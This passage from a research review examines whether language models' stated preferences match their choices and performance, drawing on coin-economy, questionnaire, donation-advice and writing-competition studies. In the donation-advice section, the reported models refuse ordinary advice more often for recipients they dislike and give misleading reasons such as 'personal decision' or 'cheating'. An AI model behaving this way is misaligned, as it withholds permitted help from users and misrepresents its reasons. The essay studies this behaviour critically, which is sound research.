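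Each model completed ten sessions in each of three conditions. In the first, it could explore freely. In the second, it received 200 coins after reading four letters and then had to pay to enter rooms, 20 coins for its favourite topics and 2 for criticism. In the third, it was paid to enter rooms instead, 2 coins for its favourite topics and 20 for criticism. The table shows what share of the letters each model read were in the room devoted to its stated interests. A model that ignored the topics would read about 25 percent of its letters there when exploring freely.

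| Model | Free exploration | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26% | 27% | about 20% |

Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 mostly went to the rooms their self-reports suggested they would prefer, while Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no preference. When rooms paid the models, Opus 4 still read slightly more letters in the room about its interests than in any other, but the two Sonnet models read most in the room full of criticism.

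Tagliabue and Dung argue that a tenfold price difference should have driven visits to the favourite room close to zero, so the models' reading about a quarter of the letters there still suggests a strong preference. This argument is hard to accept, because the coins couldn't buy anything except entry to rooms. A model could read all 20 letters after paying once, and it had enough coins to enter its favourite room ten times. The researchers acknowledge they never told the models what the coins were for.

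Judging by the logs, the models also often misunderstood the economy. Sonnet 4 didn't seem to realize that it could stay in a room and keep reading. Sonnet 3.7 went in and out of the highest-paying room without reading anything, collecting an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes. This could mean that it liked coins more than its favourite topics, or that it treated a rising number as a score to maximize. Instead of using coins, a better test would require the model to do something to reach its favourite letters, such as solve ten extra arithmetic problems.

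In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether self-reports stay consistent when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways. They adapted a 42-item questionnaire on wellbeing, with total scores from 42 to 294. Most commercial models they tried refused to answer at least 80 percent of the time, so they used the three Claude models and an open model, Hermes 3.

Asking Opus 4 to put its answer in a code block raised its average score from 178 to 204. Having Sonnet 3.7 first rate a conversation between two strangers raised its score from 210 to 253. Yet the answers within each condition were consistent, even though the models answered each item in a separate conversation. An experimenter who used only one prompt would therefore have seen a stable score, with no reason to suspect that a trivial change to the prompt would change it.

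### From stated preferences to advice and performance

A model's preferences might also affect work that it didn't choose. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), Slama, Souly and colleagues tested this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI. They asked five unnamed leading models for their preferences among 72 possible donation recipients. Rankings built from comparisons between pairs of recipients closely matched the models' direct rankings, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. They then measured several kinds of behaviour in separate conversations.

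| Behaviour | Relation to the model's stated preferences |
|---|---|
| Advising a user which of two recipients to support | Very close in all five models (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98) |
| Dividing a user's $100,000 among recipients | Close in all five (0.80 to 0.91) |
| Refusing to give such advice | All five refused more often when they liked the recipients less (0.57 to 0.83) |
| Answering reading questions to win money for a recipient | Two models did slightly better for recipients they preferred, one did worse, and two showed no clear difference |
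| Research and hacking tasks with the same kind of prize | No clear difference in any model |

The advice is a third-party choice in a delegation framing, and it matched self-report almost perfectly. This gives some support for using choices made for others in place of self-report, but the two questions may be too similar to count as independent evidence. A model that considers one charity more effective than another has reason both to say it prefers that charity and to recommend it. The match might not hold for ceiling heights, where a client's tastes could reasonably differ from the model's. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which Slama and colleagues think may have encouraged the models to use their own preferences.

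The refusals matter more to users, who might not notice that a model is readier to advise them about some charities than others. The models' explanations didn't make this clear. Three of the models said that donating is a personal decision in 51 to 61 percent of refusals involving the recipients they liked least, and in 96 to 99 percent of those involving their favourites. During the reading questions, models sometimes said they refused because answering would be cheating, although the pattern of refusals suggested that the recipient was the reason.

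The effects on performance were tiny. In the clearest case, one model's accuracy rose from 88.9 percent for its least preferred recipients to 89.5 percent for its favourites. For the research and hacking tasks, the researchers compared only ten recipients per model and say they could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training to be helpful may override preferences during a task, or that the preferences are learned associations too weak to affect much beyond advice.

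### Do preferred outcomes make models try harder?

Accuracy on a reading test is a poor measure of effort if a model already does its best on every question. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, therefore looked for tasks on which a model can do better by trying harder. Four kinds of writing qualified: essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Standard tests of science, mathematics and coding didn't qualify, because telling models to make their best effort didn't raise their scores.

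The researchers had seven models choose repeatedly between outcomes, such as saving some number of people from different countries or adopting various policies. A ranking fitted to these choices predicted about 94 percent of new ones. They then told each model that it was in a writing competition and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models that couldn't see the prize judged which text was better. If the prize made no difference, the texts from each version would win half the time.

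| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% (95 percent interval 48.7 to 53.6) |
| Instruction to make a special effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" against "a skilled essayist" (or the equivalent) | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could write better and the judges could tell when they did, but offering the models a preferred outcome had no reliable effect on the quality of their writing. Widening the gap between the two outcomes made no clear difference, nor did letting the models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't produce better texts than a competition with no stated prize.

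In an online discussion of the study, a reader objected that the models could probably tell the prize was fake. One of the researchers replied that the harmful outcomes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This reply is good but incomplete, because a model can object to helping with a bioweapon even in fiction, whereas a donation it doesn't believe in gives it no reason to work harder.

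Another reader asked whether post-training might have broken the link between what a model prefers and how well it writes, because developers reward quality regardless of the subject. The researchers had tested only post-trained models, so they couldn't rule this out. Equally good work also doesn't show a lack of preference, since a conscientious translator does equally good work for clients she likes and clients she doesn't.

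A third commenter pointed to research in which models' reports of motivation matched the tasks they chose. The researcher replied that his study kept the task the same and varied only the outcome. This distinction helps reconcile his study with Wang and colleagues' study, in which models chose what to do. A model could reliably choose writing crossword clues over sorting words and still write equally good clues whatever the prize. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that preferences measured by choices between outcomes shouldn't count as evidence of desires that motivate a model elsewhere. Their results support this for the models and tasks they tested, but don't show that choices between tasks are equally uninformative.

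Games show a similar gap. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compares preferences estimated from standard one-off questions with those estimated from models' moves in strategic games. The models appeared more concerned about their partner's payoff and the environment in their answers than in their moves. An experimenter should be cautious about using such answers to predict what a model will do in a setting where they haven't been checked.

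### Combining the three measures

None of these studies measures one preference by self-report, third-party choice and consequential choice together. An experimenter could do so for a model's preference between sorting words and writing crossword clues, as follows:

1. **Prepare the pairs.** Match the sorting and clue-writing tasks for length, and use the same pairs throughout. Put every question in a new conversation and show each pair in both orders.
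2. **Collect self-reports.** Ask which kind of task the model prefers and how strongly, in several wordings and formats. Record denials as denials, not as missing answers.
3. **Collect third-party choices.** Have the model choose a task for another assistant, and as several characters. Also ask which task most assistants would choose, as a check on its beliefs.
4. **Collect consequential choices.** Tell the model to pick a task and complete it, without using the word "prefer".
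5. **Measure strength by changing the workload.** Suppose the model picks 10 clues over sorting 50 words. Increase the number of clues until it picks each task half the time.
6. **Repeat with other models,** including one from before post-training if possible.

Measuring a preference in extra work is better than measuring it in coins because the model has to do the work. Workload also gives the three measures a common unit. If the model switches at 30 clues when it has to do the work but at 15 when it chooses for another assistant, the two methods show a preference in the same direction but of different strength. The experimenter can also ask the model to predict its own switching point and compare the prediction with the real one.

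Suppose the model favours clues on at least one measure. The main patterns would then have these likely readings:

| Self-report | Choices for others | Consequential choices | Likely reading | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clues | Clues | Clues | A stable preference, possibly one that all models share | Other models, and the prediction about most assistants |
| Denial | Clues | Clues | The denial is false in the minimal sense of "preference" | Which of the other explanations of denial fits |
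| Denial | Clues | No pattern | The choices for others reflect beliefs about them | Whether the choices change with the person or assistant |
| Clues | Clues | Sorting | The model says and recommends what sounds appealing, but something else drives its own choices | Length, difficulty and risk of mistakes |
| Clues | No pattern | Clues | The model has a preference about its own work and doesn't apply it to others | Whether it does so when it knows less about them |
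| Denial | No pattern | Clues | A preference that only the consequential choices detect | Whether a simpler rule, such as avoiding mistakes, explains it |

Agreement is most informative when the measures could easily have disagreed. If the model, other assistants and most people would all rather write clues, three matching answers may all come from human writing. It would be more convincing if all three measures showed an unusual preference, such as one for sorting words, that the model didn't expect other assistants to share. Even then, the match wouldn't prove that the self-report depends on the process that makes the choices.

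When a model's self-report and its consequential choice disagree, either could be wrong. A model that says it likes writing clues but chooses to sort words may be avoiding a task it expects to do badly. If so, making the clues easier to write should change its choice. If it still chooses sorting, the self-report is probably wrong.
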